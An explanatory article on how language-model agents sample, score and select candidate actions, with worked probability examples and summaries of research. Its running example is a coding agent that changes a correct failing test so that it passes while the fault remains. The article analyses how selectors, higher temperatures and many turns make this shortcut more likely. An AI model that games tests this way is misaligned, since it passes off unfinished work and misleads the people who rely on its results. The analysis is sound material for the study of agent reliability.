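# Language-model agents that sample candidate actions and select among them

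## What it means to sample actions and select among them

A language-model agent is a program that works on a task in rounds. In each round it sends a description of the situation to a language model, carries out the action described in the model's reply, and adds the result to the next request. Coding agents, for example, read a project's files, edit them and run its tests. The simplest agents carry out the first action the model writes. Some have the model write several alternatives, then score them and carry out the one that scores highest. Others build a plan piece by piece and drop the pieces that score badly.

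Scoring and choosing among candidate actions can change an agent's behaviour considerably without changing the underlying model. The practice is a form of inference-time scaling, which means using more computation when a model runs, without further training. In *Categories of Inference-Time Scaling for Improved LLM Reasoning*, Raschka (2026) wrote that every major provider of language models relies on some version of inference-time scaling, and listed ranking several answers and searching over solution paths among its main categories.

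### From probabilities to text

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, based on the words so far. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example in which the phrase "so long and thanks for" is followed by "all" with probability 0.44, "the" with probability 0.33, and less likely words with the remaining probability. To produce text, a program gives each word a share of the range from 0 to 1 equal to its probability, draws a random number in that range, and picks the word whose share contains it. It picks "all" 44% of the time. The program then adds "all" to the context, and the model computes new probabilities, in which "the" has 0.77. The chance of getting "all the" is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. Real models use the same procedure with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

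For a prompt x and a reply y made of tokens y₁ to y_T, the probability of the whole reply is the product of all these steps:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

An agent's builder can usually ignore individual tokens and treat the model as a function that takes a prompt and returns a probability distribution over possible replies, as Liu, Arumugam and colleagues (2026) do in *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents*. Sampling draws one reply from this distribution, so the same prompt may well produce a different reply the next time. A program can suppress most of this variation by always taking the most likely token, but an agent's behavior can still differ between runs. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) lists varying tool outputs, floating-point precision and differences between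 machines among the causes.

### From text to action

The scaffold is the program around the model that builds its prompts, reads its output, runs its actions and returns the results. Some papers call it a harness. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) treats the two words as near-synonyms, but where it distinguishes them, "scaffold" means the structural code and "harness" means the product that ships with that code inside. A scaffold can be small, and the smallest of the eleven coding systems in the study has roughly 100 lines.

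*Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (Valente, 2026) presents Ark, a small agent built to show the parts of a coding agent. Ark's central loop is 18 lines long. Every request includes standing instructions for the model to reply with a brief thought, the name of one action, and the input for that action. The model can list files, read a file, search for text, run the tests, or finish by submitting a patch (a file of proposed code changes). The scaffold checks the reply, runs the tool it names, and appends the output to a record. Because the model retains nothing between requests, the scaffold rebuilds the prompt each time from the instructions, the task and the record. The instructions also forbid the model to write the tool's output itself, presumably because a system that continues text could otherwise make up a test result and continue from it.

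One cycle of acting and reading the result is a turn, and the full sequence of actions and results in one attempt is a trajectory. Each random draw changes the record on which the next draw depends, so two attempts at the same task can differ greatly. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, ran one coding agent eight times on each of 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues with tests that decide whether a fix works. The agent solved 77 tasks in all eight attempts, 45 in only some, and 28 in none. Its pass@1, the share of tasks solved in a single attempt, averaged 68%. Its pass@8, the share solved at least once in eight attempts, was 81% (122 tasks). Choosing among eight finished attempts could therefore have raised this agent's success rate by at most 13 percentage points, and only if every choice was correct.

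An agent's behavior depends on the probability of each action or plan, which differs from the probability of any particular text because thousands of differently worded replies can lead the scaffold to open the same file. The probability of a plan is the sum of p(y | x) over every reply y that the scaffold would carry out as that plan. The proposal distribution is the full list of these probabilities for a given model, prompt, history and sampling settings. There are too many possible replies to add up, so in practice one estimates the distribution by sampling many replies and counting how often each plan occurs.

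Candidates have to be counted by their actions, not by the reasoning that precedes them, because the scaffold never receives a plan that appears only in the model's reasoning. In one trajectory reproduced in *MindForge* (2026), a study of small models trained for software work, the model located a defect in its own source code and said it would fix it, but the action it issued with that statement ran the same program again. The model made no edit until thirty actions after the original failure.

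### The running example

Suppose a coding agent must get a failing test to pass. It has run the test once, and the error message is now in its record. The test is correct and the fault lies in the code. For its next plan the model has this proposal distribution:

- find and fix the fault: 0.50
- rerun the failed command, with nothing changed: 0.30
- rewrite the whole module that contains the fault: 0.19
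- change the test so that it passes while the fault remains: 0.01

The numbers are invented to make the arithmetic easy, but agents do make all these kinds of move. *MindForge* measured how often an agent edits its implementation in the next action after a failed check. The specially trained model did so 48.8% of the time, and the model it started from did so 31.8% of the time. Otherwise, the next action was a further probe, a retry or something unrelated. These figures support the example only in rough outline, because they count single actions and a plan to find a fault will often start with reading a file. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) found agents that reran the same tests without having modified their patch. In a related case, an agent ran one test eight times within nine steps, filtering the output differently as it tried to diagnose two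 errors.

"Changing the test" needs a narrow definition because most edits to test files are harmless. According to *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026), 81.5% of the patches that agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified edited a test file, and a reviewer might welcome many of those edits. Sometimes even changing a failing test is correct. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* describes an issue in Django, a web framework, where the one test still failing was out of date and the correct solution was to update it. The running example assumes that the test is right, so changing it hides the fault.

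### Plans generated, scored and executed

*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) describes an agent's decision as a cycle in which the agent proposes one or more actions, evaluates them, selects one, and executes it. A candidate is an action, partial plan, or finished attempt that the model has proposed and the agent may still choose. The selector is whatever makes the choice, such as a test suite, a vote among the candidates, a scoring model trained for the purpose, or a second language model instructed to judge.

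That cycle produces three sets of plans, each a subset of the one before. The first contains the plans the model generates at a given decision. It is usually much smaller than the set of plans the model could have generated, which includes every plan with a probability above zero. The second contains the plans the selector scores. It can be smaller than the first because the scaffold may discard duplicates and replies it cannot parse before scoring. The third contains the plans the scaffold executes.

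An agent that takes the model's first proposal has no selector, so its one plan counts as scored by default. An action counts as executed if its effects remain when the agent moves on. This normally excludes the trial runs that some selectors need before they can score a candidate. A test suite, for example, cannot score a patch without running the patched code. In *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models*, Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2024) describe a search method in which the environment responds to every sampled action before the model scores it. They restrict the method to tasks where the agent can go back to an earlier state. If the agent cannot go back, as after sending an email, a trial run counts as an execution.

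Four designs generate candidate actions differently. A single-proposal loop, best known in the form of ReAct (short for reasoning and acting), takes one action per turn from the model and runs it. Best-of-n draws n candidates independently and keeps the one the selector ranks highest. Tree of Thoughts (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) extends several partial plans at once and keeps the most promising. Monte Carlo tree search, which Zhou's group adapted to language agents, directs further sampling towards branches that have scored well or that it has seldom tried.

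| Design | Generated | Scored | Executed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-proposal loop | One action per turn | That action, by default | That action |
| Best-of-n | n candidates | Normally all n | The highest-scoring candidate |
| Tree of Thoughts | k next steps from each partial plan still in play | Every extended partial plan; the best b survive | One final answer |
| Monte Carlo tree search, as in Zhou and colleagues | n actions from each point the search expands | Each new point, after a trial run | One trajectory |

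The Tree of Thoughts row describes the breadth-first version of the method. When that search drops a partial plan, the model never generates the complete plans that would have extended it.

Single-proposal loops remain the most common design among open coding agents. Rombaut (2026) read the source code of 13 agents for *Inside the Scaffold* and found that seven used such a loop as their main structure. Among the exceptions, Agentless generates 20 patches by default and picks one by majority vote, and Moatless Tools runs a full Monte Carlo tree search. Moatless Tools can also run as an ordinary loop without changes to its inner agent's code, so a user can alter all three sets through a configuration setting.

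In the running example, suppose a best-of-4 agent draws "find and fix", "rerun", "find and fix" again, and "rewrite". If the two fixes are identical, the scaffold may drop one, leaving three plans to score. It then executes one of them. The selector ranks the plans by a proxy score, the number it maximises, which stands in for the quality the user wants. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024), a survey of methods for generating text, describes a reward function that stands in for what the user would find acceptable, and a scoring function that stands in for the reward. If the proxy score is simply whether the test passes, a successful fix gets full marks and a bare rerun gets nothing, but changing the test would also get full marks. A plan that gets a high proxy score without doing the task as intended is a shortcut.

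A selector, however good, can only choose a plan that the model has sampled, but it can make an unlikely plan much more likely to be executed. The agent of Shen and colleagues failed all eight attempts on 28 tasks, so a selector would have had no successful attempt to choose from on those tasks. More draws might have produced one, since an agent that succeeds one time in ten still fails eight in a row about 43% of the time. The probability that at least one sampled candidate is good enough, called coverage, rises with the number of independent draws, and so does the probability that at least one is bad. Changing the test has a probability of 0.01, so a single-proposal agent does it once in a hundred decisions. With ten draws, at least one candidate changes the test 1 − 0.99¹⁰ of the time, or 9.6%, and a selector that always ranks that plan first will execute it nearly ten times as often as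 the model alone would have. Welleck and colleagues warn of this effect in best-of-n, where selecting with a learned scoring function can return a high-scoring output that nobody wanted.

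## Setting what the model proposes

Training partly determines the proposal distribution before the agent's builder starts work. The builder controls the rest through the prompt, the record of earlier turns, and two sampling settings, temperature and top-p.

### Training and the prompt

In pretraining, a model learns to predict a very large body of text, mostly human writing. The result is the base model, whose probabilities reflect how often things occur in that text. Later training tends to narrow these probabilities. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked models to name US states. When asked for one state, the models kept giving the same few, such as California and Texas. When asked for several states with their probabilities, they gave answers that, averaged over ten trials, came close to the frequencies in RedPajama, an open collection of pretraining text. For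 Claude 4 Sonnet, the KL divergence between the two was 0.12. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution differs from another, and is 0 when they are identical.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the narrowing to a human taste for the familiar. In a common form of later training, people compare replies and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Suppose the raters reward a reply y to a prompt x for its true quality r(x, y), plus a bonus of α log q(y | x) for being typical, where q is the base model's probability. Training usually also subtracts a penalty, β times the KL divergence from the base model. The distribution that does best under this objective is

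p(y | x) ∝ q(y | x)^γ × exp(r(x, y) / β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Any positive α makes γ larger than 1. If γ is 2, a reply that was ten times as common as an equally good one becomes a hundred times as common. On 6,874 pairs of replies rated equally correct, the estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65, depending on which base model supplied q. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, a study of book reviews and code, also identifies training after pretraining as the likely cause.

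The prompt also shifts the distribution of proposed actions, and an agent's record of earlier turns is part of its prompt. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) examined how models choose between two options when neither is objectively right. The wording of the prompt changed the strength of several preferences and reversed some of them. A builder who rewords an agent's standing instructions may therefore unintentionally change which plans the agent proposes most often.

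### Temperature and top-p

At each step the model computes a score z_i for every possible next token. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, and the temperature T enters as a divisor:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

At T = 1, these are the model's own probabilities. Any other temperature has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1. Temperatures below 1 shift probability toward the most likely tokens, and temperatures above 1 make the probabilities more even.

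In the running example, suppose a single token decides which of the four plans the agent follows. At T = 0.5 the program squares the probabilities, which gives 0.25, 0.09, 0.0361 and 0.0001, with a sum of 0.3762. The probability of the plan that changes the test falls from 1% to 0.0001 / 0.3762, or 0.03%. At T = 2 the program takes square roots, and the probability of that plan rises from 1% to 0.1 / 1.791, or 5.6%.

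| Plan | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find and fix the fault | 66.5% | 50% | 39.5% |
| Rerun the command | 23.9% | 30% | 30.6% |
| Rewrite the module | 9.6% | 19% | 24.3% |
| Change the test | 0.03% | 1% | 5.6% |
| Chance that ten draws include "change the test" | 0.3% | 9.6% | 44% |

Top-p sampling, or nucleus sampling, removes unlikely tokens. The program sorts the tokens by probability, keeps the shortest list whose total reaches p, and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. With p = 0.95 and T = 1, the first three plans total 0.99, so the fourth plan, changing the test, drops to zero probability. At T = 2, if the program applies the temperature before the cut-off, the first three total only 0.944 and the fourth stays in. Raising the temperature to get more variety can therefore readmit a plan that top-p had been excluding.

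Real plans take many tokens, so the arithmetic is only approximate for them. Top-p tests each token separately, so a rare plan can still be sampled if each of its tokens is reasonably likely after the ones before it. A plan to change the test might begin with an ordinary step, opening the test file, and risk being cut off only when the edit begins. A low temperature may also favor a plan with one standard opening over a plan that the model can start in a hundred different ways, even if the two are equally likely at T = 1.

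### Possible plans and reachable plans

The exponential function is never zero, so a softmax without a cut-off gives some probability to every token, and therefore to every finite text that the generation rules allow (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025, *The Invisible Leash?*). Asking whether a model could ever produce a given plan is then nearly pointless, because the answer is almost always yes. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that even picking tokens uniformly at random would produce a correct solution after an astronomically large number of attempts.

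A more useful comparison is between the plan's probability, s, and the number of draws, n. The probability that at least one draw contains the plan is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. For a rare plan, this is about 63% when n equals 1/s, 95% when n equals 3/s, and close to zero when n is far below 1/s. A one-in-a-million plan has a 0.001% chance of appearing in ten draws but a 63% chance of appearing in a million, so the builder of a widely used agent has to count draws across all its users.

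The same formula limits what a test can rule out. If a plan does not appear in n independent samples, one can be 95% confident only that its probability is below about 3/n. For example, a plan that never appears in 100 samples could still occur about 3% of the time.

The chance of sampling a particular trajectory falls quickly with its length because the probabilities of its steps multiply. If each of twenty decisions has a 50% chance of going the required way, all twenty will do so about once in a million attempts.

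### Why samples repeat, and what helps

When a model's distribution over plans is concentrated, independent draws from it mostly return the same few plans. In the running example, ten draws contain 2.9 different plans on average. Actual models can be far more repetitive. In an example from *SimpleStrat*, a method for making model output more varied, a model playing rock paper scissors picked rock 99 times out of 100.

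Raising the temperature helps less than one might hope, because much of the added variety is in the wording. In *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation*, Wang, Cassano and colleagues (2024) observed that repeated samples of a program, even at high temperatures, often differed in minor details but kept the same mistaken idea. Wu and colleagues found that, after further training, some models they tested became less predictable from token to token even as their final answers became more alike.

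Wang and colleagues proposed sampling ideas first and then programs. To check that success depended mainly on the idea, they had GPT-4o-mini write five solution ideas for each of 75 programming problems, and 25 programs for each idea. Success rates moved towards 0% or 100% once the idea was fixed, so most further programs written from a bad idea were wasted.

PlanSearch first asks the model for observations about the problem, typically three to six. The scaffold forms every subset of at most two observations, including the empty one, so four observations give 11 subsets. For each subset the model derives further observations, which the scaffold combines in the same way. The model then writes a plain-language strategy for each combination, writes another for variety, and turns the strategies into code. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competition programming problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 41.4%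 of problems in a single attempt. Its pass@200 was 60.6% with ordinary repeated sampling and 77.0% with PlanSearch. Because the comparison holds the model and the number of attempts fixed, it is still good evidence that varied ideas raise coverage, even though models have improved greatly since 2024. The comparison doesn't show that a selector could find the successful attempt among the 200.

A remedy that takes less compute is to ask for several candidates in one reply. In *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses*, Troshin, Saparina and colleagues distinguish enumeration, in which the model writes n candidates in one pass, from iterative sampling, in which it proposes them one at a time while seeing the earlier ones. Both methods let the model avoid repeating itself, which it cannot do when candidates are sampled independently.

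Verbalized sampling is a form of enumeration in which the model also states a probability for each candidate. The prompt asks for, say, five responses with their probabilities, and may ask for responses whose probability is below 0.10. Zhang and colleagues reported 1.6 to 2.1 times the diversity of direct prompting in creative writing, and recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity. They also noticed that quality fell when the model had to give too many candidates in one reply.

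The probabilities may add little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with a plain request for all the answers, using questions with many answers. It tested GPT-4o with two prompt formats and allowed up to 50 answers. In one format, the model covered 68.6% of the answers when asked for probabilities and 68.1% when not. In the other, it covered 84.3% when asked for them and 89.8% when not. The format made more difference than the probabilities. Listing facts differs from writing stories, so both studies' results may hold for their own tasks, but an agent's builder should probably try the plain list first.

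According to *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, models write long lists of options by going through broad themes and producing several options from each. *Inducing Sustained Creativity and Diversity in Large Language Models* warns that methods designed to diversify a small set of answers start to produce repeats when a user wants many more.

Asking for a list also changes how often rare plans appear, including bad ones. If the agent in the running example asks for four different plans and the model knows only those four, the list will always contain "change the test", whereas ten independent draws would include it 9.6% of the time. The numbers that the model writes beside its plans offer little protection, because they are also generated text and need not match the probability that the model would have acted on each plan.

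Another approach is to draw candidates from several models. *ROBON* (Geuter and Kornhardt, 2025) tested this with four models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics and science questions. With 256 samples per question, best-of-n on any one model answered between 56.2% and 56.4% correctly, and dividing the samples equally among the four gave 56.0%. The paper's own method adds one response at a time, choosing the model by a reward score and by how far the answers agree. It reached 58.1%, a modest gain given error bars of about 1.2 points, and showed no gain with 16 samples. Mixing may help little because the models are too similar. *Scientists tested the creativity of AI models* (Dolan, 2026) reports a study by Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett in which different chatbots gave highly similar responses to creative tasks.

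### Does reinforcement learning add new plans?

Most models that run agents have also been trained with reinforcement learning. In one form, the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes successful attempts more likely and failed ones less likely. Researchers disagree about whether this gives the model new solutions or only makes its existing ones more frequent.

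Yue and colleagues compared base models with their trained versions on mathematics, code and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 percentage points with 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this, because when the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest questions in one benchmark, they found at least one sound derivation for 24 of the 25 questions the base model had solved. Raising the trained model's temperature didn't close the gap. They concluded that training had concentrated probability on solutions the base model could already reach, and had lost others. Training on a stronger model's worked solutions, by contrast,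 did widen the range of solutions a model could reach.

Both models ran at a temperature of 0.6 with a top-p of 0.95, which limits the comparison. With these settings, neither could produce solutions that depended on very unlikely tokens, however large k was.

The 2025 paper ProRL, which presents a recipe for much longer training runs, argues in reply that the pattern holds only in fields where the base model is already well trained, and that elsewhere reinforcement learning can add a good deal. Wu and colleagues tested two ProRL models question by question, with up to 16,384 samples for some questions. The second solved 48 questions that its starting model never solved, and 39 of those were outside mathematics, which fits that claim. But it also failed on 175 questions that the starting model had solved, out of about 3,400. On hard graph-coloring puzzles it scored 96% in one attempt against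 12% for the starting model, yet both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a task about counting legs, it scored 28% against the starting model's 4% in one attempt, but 30% against 40% with 1,024 attempts.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that a fall in overall pass@256 can hide gains on some problems. During training, the model typically makes eight attempts at each problem. A problem with one success in eight has an estimated pass@256 of almost exactly 1, because 1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶ differs from 1 by about 10⁻¹⁵. More training on that problem cannot raise its pass@256 but continues to narrow the model's output. In their experiment, training from the 5th to the 20th pass through the data raised pass@1 from 37.3% to 37.7% and cut pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%. Some problems that the base model failed 256 times nevertheless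 became solvable early in training. When the researchers trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

Other evidence for new solutions comes from mazes. In *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025), a vision-language model solved none of the longer mazes in 512 attempts at each, but its trained version solved some of them. The study infers that the base model contained no valid solutions at all, but 512 failures can't establish this, since they are compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.6% on any single maze.

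A theoretical paper from November 2026 shows how training can lose good solutions while its average reward improves. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, measure a model π by

C = average over prompts x of 1 / π(best replies | x)

For one prompt, this is the expected number of draws needed to get a best reply. They call it response coverage, and lower is better, unlike coverage as defined earlier. They construct a case in which the base model needs at most six draws on average, then train it with REINFORCE, the basic algorithm behind the popular methods PPO and GRPO. Before the model settles within ε of the maximum reward, the number of draws it needs rises to a level exponential in 1/√ε, so dividing ε by four doubles the exponent.

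This happens because each update raises a reply's score in proportion to its current probability times how far its reward exceeds the average. A common, fairly good reply can therefore gain score faster than a rarer, better one. Once the best reply has become very rare, training hardly ever reinforces it, and recovery takes exponentially many steps. A KL penalty that keeps the model close to its base doesn't prevent this, because a penalty weak enough to allow real improvement takes effect only after the best reply has become rare. Huang and colleagues prove that a strong penalty works for a simplified class of models if its reference point is repeatedly reset to the latest version of the model.

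The theorem shows that collapse can happen, but not how often it does. The guarantee for the remedy is also narrower than it may appear. The proof covers how quickly training reaches a best reply, not whether training keeps every solution the base model had. ProRL already used periodic resets, and Wu and colleagues still counted more losses than gains.

For agents, the results favor reinforcement learning more. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a search agent on questions that need two look-ups, where the second depends on what the first returns. With 64 attempts per question, the trained agent solved 81 of 100 questions and the base model solved 77. The trained agent solved five that the base model missed and missed one that the base model solved, a difference that chance could easily produce. On mathematics without tools,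 both solved 84. The study calls the result an expansion of capability, but says that training reweighted strategies the base model already had.

*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found that trained agents outperformed their base models at every number of attempts tested, but their individual actions were no better on the whole. Given identical situations in a coding task, the trained model chose the better next action 46.8% of the time, compared with 67.3% after the researchers inserted a mistake. The base model also gave the trained model's actions probabilities not far below those of its own.

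Successful whole trajectories from the trained agent, however, had a log-likelihood ratio of about 228 in favor of the trained model, compared with 26 for successful ones from the base model. With natural logarithms, 228 is a factor of about 10⁹⁹. That figure overstates the difference between the plans, because it compares exact text, including the reasoning, and the base model might take the same actions but word them differently. But it is consistent with how probabilities multiply over a long trajectory, which can make the base model almost never complete the whole sequence even when each step is plausible.

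A February 2026 survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, called the dispute unresolved, and part of it is over what counts as new. If every text starts with some positive probability, training can only reweight texts the model could already produce. But a plan whose probability rises from one in a billion to one in ten is new in practice to anyone who draws a hundred samples. In that sense, reinforcement learning seems to add some plans, particularly in tasks with many steps, though on single-answer problems it often removes more than it adds. Nearly all of this evidence comes from models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, so it is weak evidence of what training can add to the strongest current systems. A builder who draws only a few candidates will usually do better with the trained model, but one who can draw hundreds and has a reliable selector should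 measure both the trained model and the base model.

### Do the options resemble human ones?

Pretraining text is mostly human writing, so a model's options might resemble those that people think of, but few studies have tested this directly. Research on people suggests that what comes to mind depends on both how common an option is and how good it is. *Exploring Value Biases* (Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues, 2024) looked for the same tendency in GPT-4. The researchers asked the model for the average amount of something, such as daily hours of television, then for the ideal amount, and then for the first number that came to mind. In 24 of 36 categories, the third number was on the same side of the average as the ideal.

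This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because 28 of the 36 "first numbers" in the study's table lie between 2 and 5 whatever the question, including 3.7 calories a day. The ideal is usually below the average, and often zero (lies told, students bullied), so a model that answered every question with a small number would appear to lean towards the ideal. A second experiment avoids this problem by using an invented hobby, "glubbing", with a prompt that gave both typical hours and grades for how good they were. The model's answers still shifted towards the better-graded hours. However, GPT-4's ideal values did not correlate with people's in the study, so the model and people could both favor good options and still produce different ones.

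People and models also produce options in different orders. People typically produce their best options first and their most idiosyncratic last. In *Different Trajectories through Option Space in Humans and LLMs*, Dracheva and Phillips (2024) used similarity of meaning to compare series of options from people and models. GPT-3 returned to groups of related options more often than people did, while GPT-4 returned less often than people and spent less time in each group. Both models are now old, and they differed from people in opposite ways, so these results are a poor guide to how a current model behaves.

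How closely a model's responses resemble people's probably depends on its settings and prompts. *Modeling the Human Lexicon under Temperature Variations* (2026) compared human word associations with those of three open models at several temperatures. Zhang and colleagues simulated people deciding how much to donate to charity, and verbalized sampling produced amounts much closer to the human distribution than direct prompting did. The resemblance thus depends partly on the scaffold, and a result from one prompt may not hold for another.

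All these tests use numbers, single words, short lists or dialogue. None compares the plans a coding agent samples for fixing a failing test with the plans programmers would consider. Arguing that an agent is safe because its options are human-like would require that kind of evidence.

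## Running one proposal per turn

Most open coding agents draw one action per turn and run it, following a pattern that dates from 2022.

### The ReAct loop

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) lets a model write reasoning text between its actions. In each turn the model writes a thought, which has no effect outside the record, and then an action. The scaffold runs the action and adds the result, called an observation, to the record. The loop ends when the model issues a finishing action or reaches the turn limit.

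The record at turn t is c_t = (o₁, a₁, …, a_{t−1}, o_t), where each o is an observation and each a is an action. The model samples its next action from π(a_t | c_t). A thought counts as an action that produces no observation, but it joins the record and so changes the probabilities of everything that follows.

An invented trace for the running example might look like this:

| Turn | Thought | Action | Observation |
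|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The total is too low. Find where the code adds it up. | Search for "total" | One match, in the cart module |
| 2 | The loop may skip an item. | Read the cart module | The loop stops one item early |
| 3 | Extend the loop to the last item. | Edit the cart module | File saved |
| 4 | Check the fix. | Run the failing test | Test passes |

The original ReAct experiments used PaLM-540B, a Google model, with one to six worked examples in the prompt. For two sets of factual questions, the model could search Wikipedia for a page, look up a phrase on it, or finish with an answer. Yao and colleagues compared the ReAct prompts with versions that had the thoughts or the actions removed.

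| Test | Thoughts only | Actions only | ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, questions that need several Wikipedia passages | 29.4% | 25.7% | 27.4% |
| FEVER, checking factual claims | 56.3% | 58.9% | 60.9% |
| ALFWorld, household tasks in a text game (best of six prompts) | – | 45% | 71% |
| WebShop, buying a product that fits a request | – | 30.1% | 40.0% |

The ALFWorld figures overstate how well both methods typically do. ReAct, for example, averaged only 57% over its six prompts. On HotpotQA, thoughts alone did slightly better than ReAct but more often relied on invented facts. In a manual review of 50 failures from each method, invented facts accounted for 56% of the failures with thoughts alone and none of ReAct's. ReAct's most common failure, at 47%, was faulty reasoning, which included getting stuck repeating earlier thoughts and actions.

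*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputed the explanation for these gains. It found that success on tasks such as ALFWorld came from the close similarity between the worked examples and the task, not from interleaving thoughts with actions. Current models are trained to use tools and probably depend much less on worked examples, so neither paper provides much evidence of how well the loop works today.

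### A minimal loop today

mini-SWE-agent, from the team behind SWE-bench, is a current example. According to its README, *mini-swe-agent*, the agent class has about 100 lines of Python. *Notes on mini-swe-agent* (2025) describes how it works. The agent's only tool is bash (a standard command shell), and the scaffold extracts each command from the text of the model's reply. If the reply has the wrong format or the command takes too long, the scaffold adds an error message to the conversation and continues.

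Such a small loop can perform well. In a tutorial on building a similar agent, Lieret, Jimenez and colleagues report a score of up to 74% on SWE-bench Verified, a few percent below highly optimized agents. According to the README, mini-SWE-agent also beat Claude Code and Codex, two commercial coding agents, on a benchmark called DeepSWE. SWE-bench uses the loop to compare language models because the loop adds so little of its own.

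In a loop like this, the scaffold runs every action the model proposes, unless the reply contains no command it can run. It doesn't compare plans or reject any for being bad.

The model can correct a bad action only in a later turn. After changing the test, it might review its edits and restore the original, but when the test passes, it has little reason to look.

### How a rare plan adds up over turns

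If an agent has probability s of proposing a plan at each turn, it will execute that plan at least once in T turns with probability 1 − (1 − s)^T. If s is 1%, the probability over 40 turns is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%, and it passes 50% at turn 69. Keeping the total risk over 40 turns down to 1% would require s to be about 1 in 4,000.

This is the same formula as for the chance that a rare plan appears among several draws, but here the agent executes every draw. A best-of-40 agent would also have a 33% chance of generating the plan, but it might then discard it.

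The 33% figure applies when the agent faces the decision 40 times, as it might on a long job with many failing tests. On a single test, the run would usually end sooner. Suppose it ends when the agent either fixes the fault (0.50) or changes the test (0.01), and the other two plans only use up a turn. The probability that the agent changes the test first is then 0.01 / 0.51, or about 2%.

The calculation also assumes that the probability stays constant. It doesn't, because each result becomes part of the next prompt. If s_t is the plan's probability at turn t, given that the agent has not yet carried it out, the chance of at least one execution is

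1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂) … (1 − s_T)

Suppose the probability that an agent changes the test is 0.2% on each of the first 30 turns, then 5% on each of the last ten, after many honest fixes have failed. The probability that it changes the test at least once is 44%. A builder who measured the probability only at the first turn and assumed it was constant would have predicted 8%. An action's probability can also fall. For example, a model that reruns a command and sees the same error has good reason not to rerun it again.

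Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measured one way the record changes later behavior. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to words. At each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have a 50% chance of making no errors in 69 turns. The best model tested was nearly perfect on the first turn, but its chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns.

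To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors. Accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level even when the earlier answers contained no errors, so length alone caused some of the decline. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose, even in larger models. Models that reasoned before answering were largely unaffected by earlier mistakes. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) cites a related finding that models that go wrong in a conversation do not recover.

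This experiment shows that a probability measured with a clean record may not hold for a record full of mistakes. The mistakes were errors in addition, not shortcuts, so the experiment doesn't show that an agent that has changed one test is more likely to change another.

### Options inside the model's reasoning

A reasoning model has learned in training to write long reasoning before it answers. In the running example, it might consider fixing the fault, rewriting the module and changing the test, then reject the last two and issue the fix as its one action. The rejected options never become candidates, so a selector cannot score them. Liu and colleagues therefore treat a reasoning model as a single module in an agent's design.

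A plan's probability is a sum over all the complete replies that propose it, including their reasoning, so the proposal distribution already reflects any comparison the model makes while reasoning. If the model considers changing the test in 20% of its replies and chooses to do so in 5% of those, the plan has a probability of 1%. Another agent might consider the plan in only 1% of its replies but choose it every time. Both agents propose the plan equally often, but a small change to the prompt could affect them very differently.

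#### How systematic is the search?

Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, argued that reasoning models wander among options. They began with a simple model of search. Each of d levels offers two branches, m of the final positions are solutions, and at each branching point the searcher overlooks one branch with probability 1 − q. The chance of finding a solution is then

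1 − (1 − q^(d−1))^m

With q = 0.95 and five solutions, the searcher succeeds more than 99.9% of the time at depth 5 but only 34% of the time at depth 50. A test with short problems would therefore not reveal the weakness.

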